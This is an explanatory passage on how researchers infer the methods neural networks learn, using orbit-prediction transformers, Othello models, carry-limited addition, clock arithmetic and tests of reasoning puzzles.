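In the simulations, the force between a planet and its sun followed Newton's law, so it was proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the model further to predict the size of this force, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so it did not depend on distance. The same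 procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it uses separate heuristics for different tasks. The result is good evidence that the transformer had no law of gravity ready to apply to a new question, but weaker evidence about how it predicts orbits, because predicting an orbit does not require calculating a force. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them, and someone who knows a planet's ellipse and how fast the planet moves along it can predict its position without knowing about gravity.

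The same paper found that Othello models trained to predict legal moves may learn little more than that task requires. When the researchers trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, used the orbits' coordinates directly as inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so their model had to learn which tokens represented neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the earlier positions during training so that the model would learn to cope with its own small errors.

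The model's method depended on how many earlier positions it could use. With 100 positions, its activations contained the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly and the force less precisely, and with only two, the reverse was true. So the same kind of network, trained on the same orbits, could learn something like Kepler's method or something like Newton's.

The force can be calculated almost directly from two positions and a good prediction of the third, which makes the result for force less surprising. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), covering 0.2 units of distance in each time step of 0.2 units. Three successive positions are (0.980, −0.199), (1, 0) and (0.980, 0.199). Adding the first and third and subtracting twice the second gives about (−0.040, 0). Dividing by the square of the time step, 0.04, gives (−1, 0) after rounding, which is the planet's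 acceleration towards the sun, or the force per unit of mass. A probe could therefore find the force if the model kept its two inputs and its prediction in a form the probe could read.

Liu and colleagues did not edit the force inside the model to test whether its predictions changed, and they used a simpler set-up than the original study, with a single time step. They acknowledge that a probe can find only quantities researchers already know to look for. They also speculate that a Newtonian model would handle radically new situations better. Within the task, however, the models with longer contexts predicted more accurately over many steps, so the training objective did not favour Newton's method.

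The ellipse method is a task algorithm for predicting the orbit of a single planet around a sun. If a second planet exerts a strong pull, the orbit is no longer an exact ellipse and the method fails. This is a failure to generalise, but it does not show that the model was comparing new orbits with remembered ones.

### Inferring a method from successes and failures

A task algorithm can also fail because the network has too few steps to finish it. Suppose an eight-layer network adds column by column and can move a carried 1 only one column per layer. It gets 99,999,999 + 1 right, because the carry moves eight columns, but it fails on 999,999,999 + 1, which needs nine. A carry rarely has to move more than eight columns, so the network would still get almost every sum of two random 20-digit numbers right.

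Limited precision can have a similar effect. If a network adds with angles at frequency 1, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.62 on the seven-hour clock and 0.998 on a 113-hour clock, while the right answer scores 1 on both. A network that keeps only two decimal places can tell the right answer from its neighbours on the small clock but not on the large one, even though it uses the same method on both.

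People who know a rule also make mistakes when they apply it. Someone who can add may lose track of a carry in a long sum, or forget to start again at 0 when adding on a ten-hour clock. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion. Millière and Buckner recommend making the same distinction for language models, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question.

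Success on a test can also mislead, because the model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, in its training text, or may exploit a regularity in the test that has nothing to do with the task. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested language models on puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the order completely. But when two sets of clues left the same orders possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so this result mainly shows how a second test can expose a weakness that the first one misses.

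A model cannot have memorised the solution to a mathematical problem that nobody had solved before, or to a puzzle whose rules someone invented after the model's training ended. Solving such problems counts strongly against the crude version of the critics' claim, that the model repeats its training text. It does not show how the model found the solution, which could be by combining familiar steps, by trying many possibilities and checking them, or by some more general procedure. The careful version of the claim, that models handle only inputs that resemble their training data in some relevant way, is harder to test with such problems because a new problem may still require steps similar to those in old ones.

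The pattern of errors is often more informative than their number, because different methods fail on different inputs. The averaging rule fails on the seven-hour clock when the answer is 0 or 6, however large the numbers are. The eight-layer adder fails only when a carry has to travel more than eight columns. If both got 99 per cent on an addition test, the score would not distinguish them, but a few sums chosen for their long carries would. Beckmann and colleagues used this kind of evidence when they traced many of the taxi model's illegal turns to other intersections where those turns were legal.
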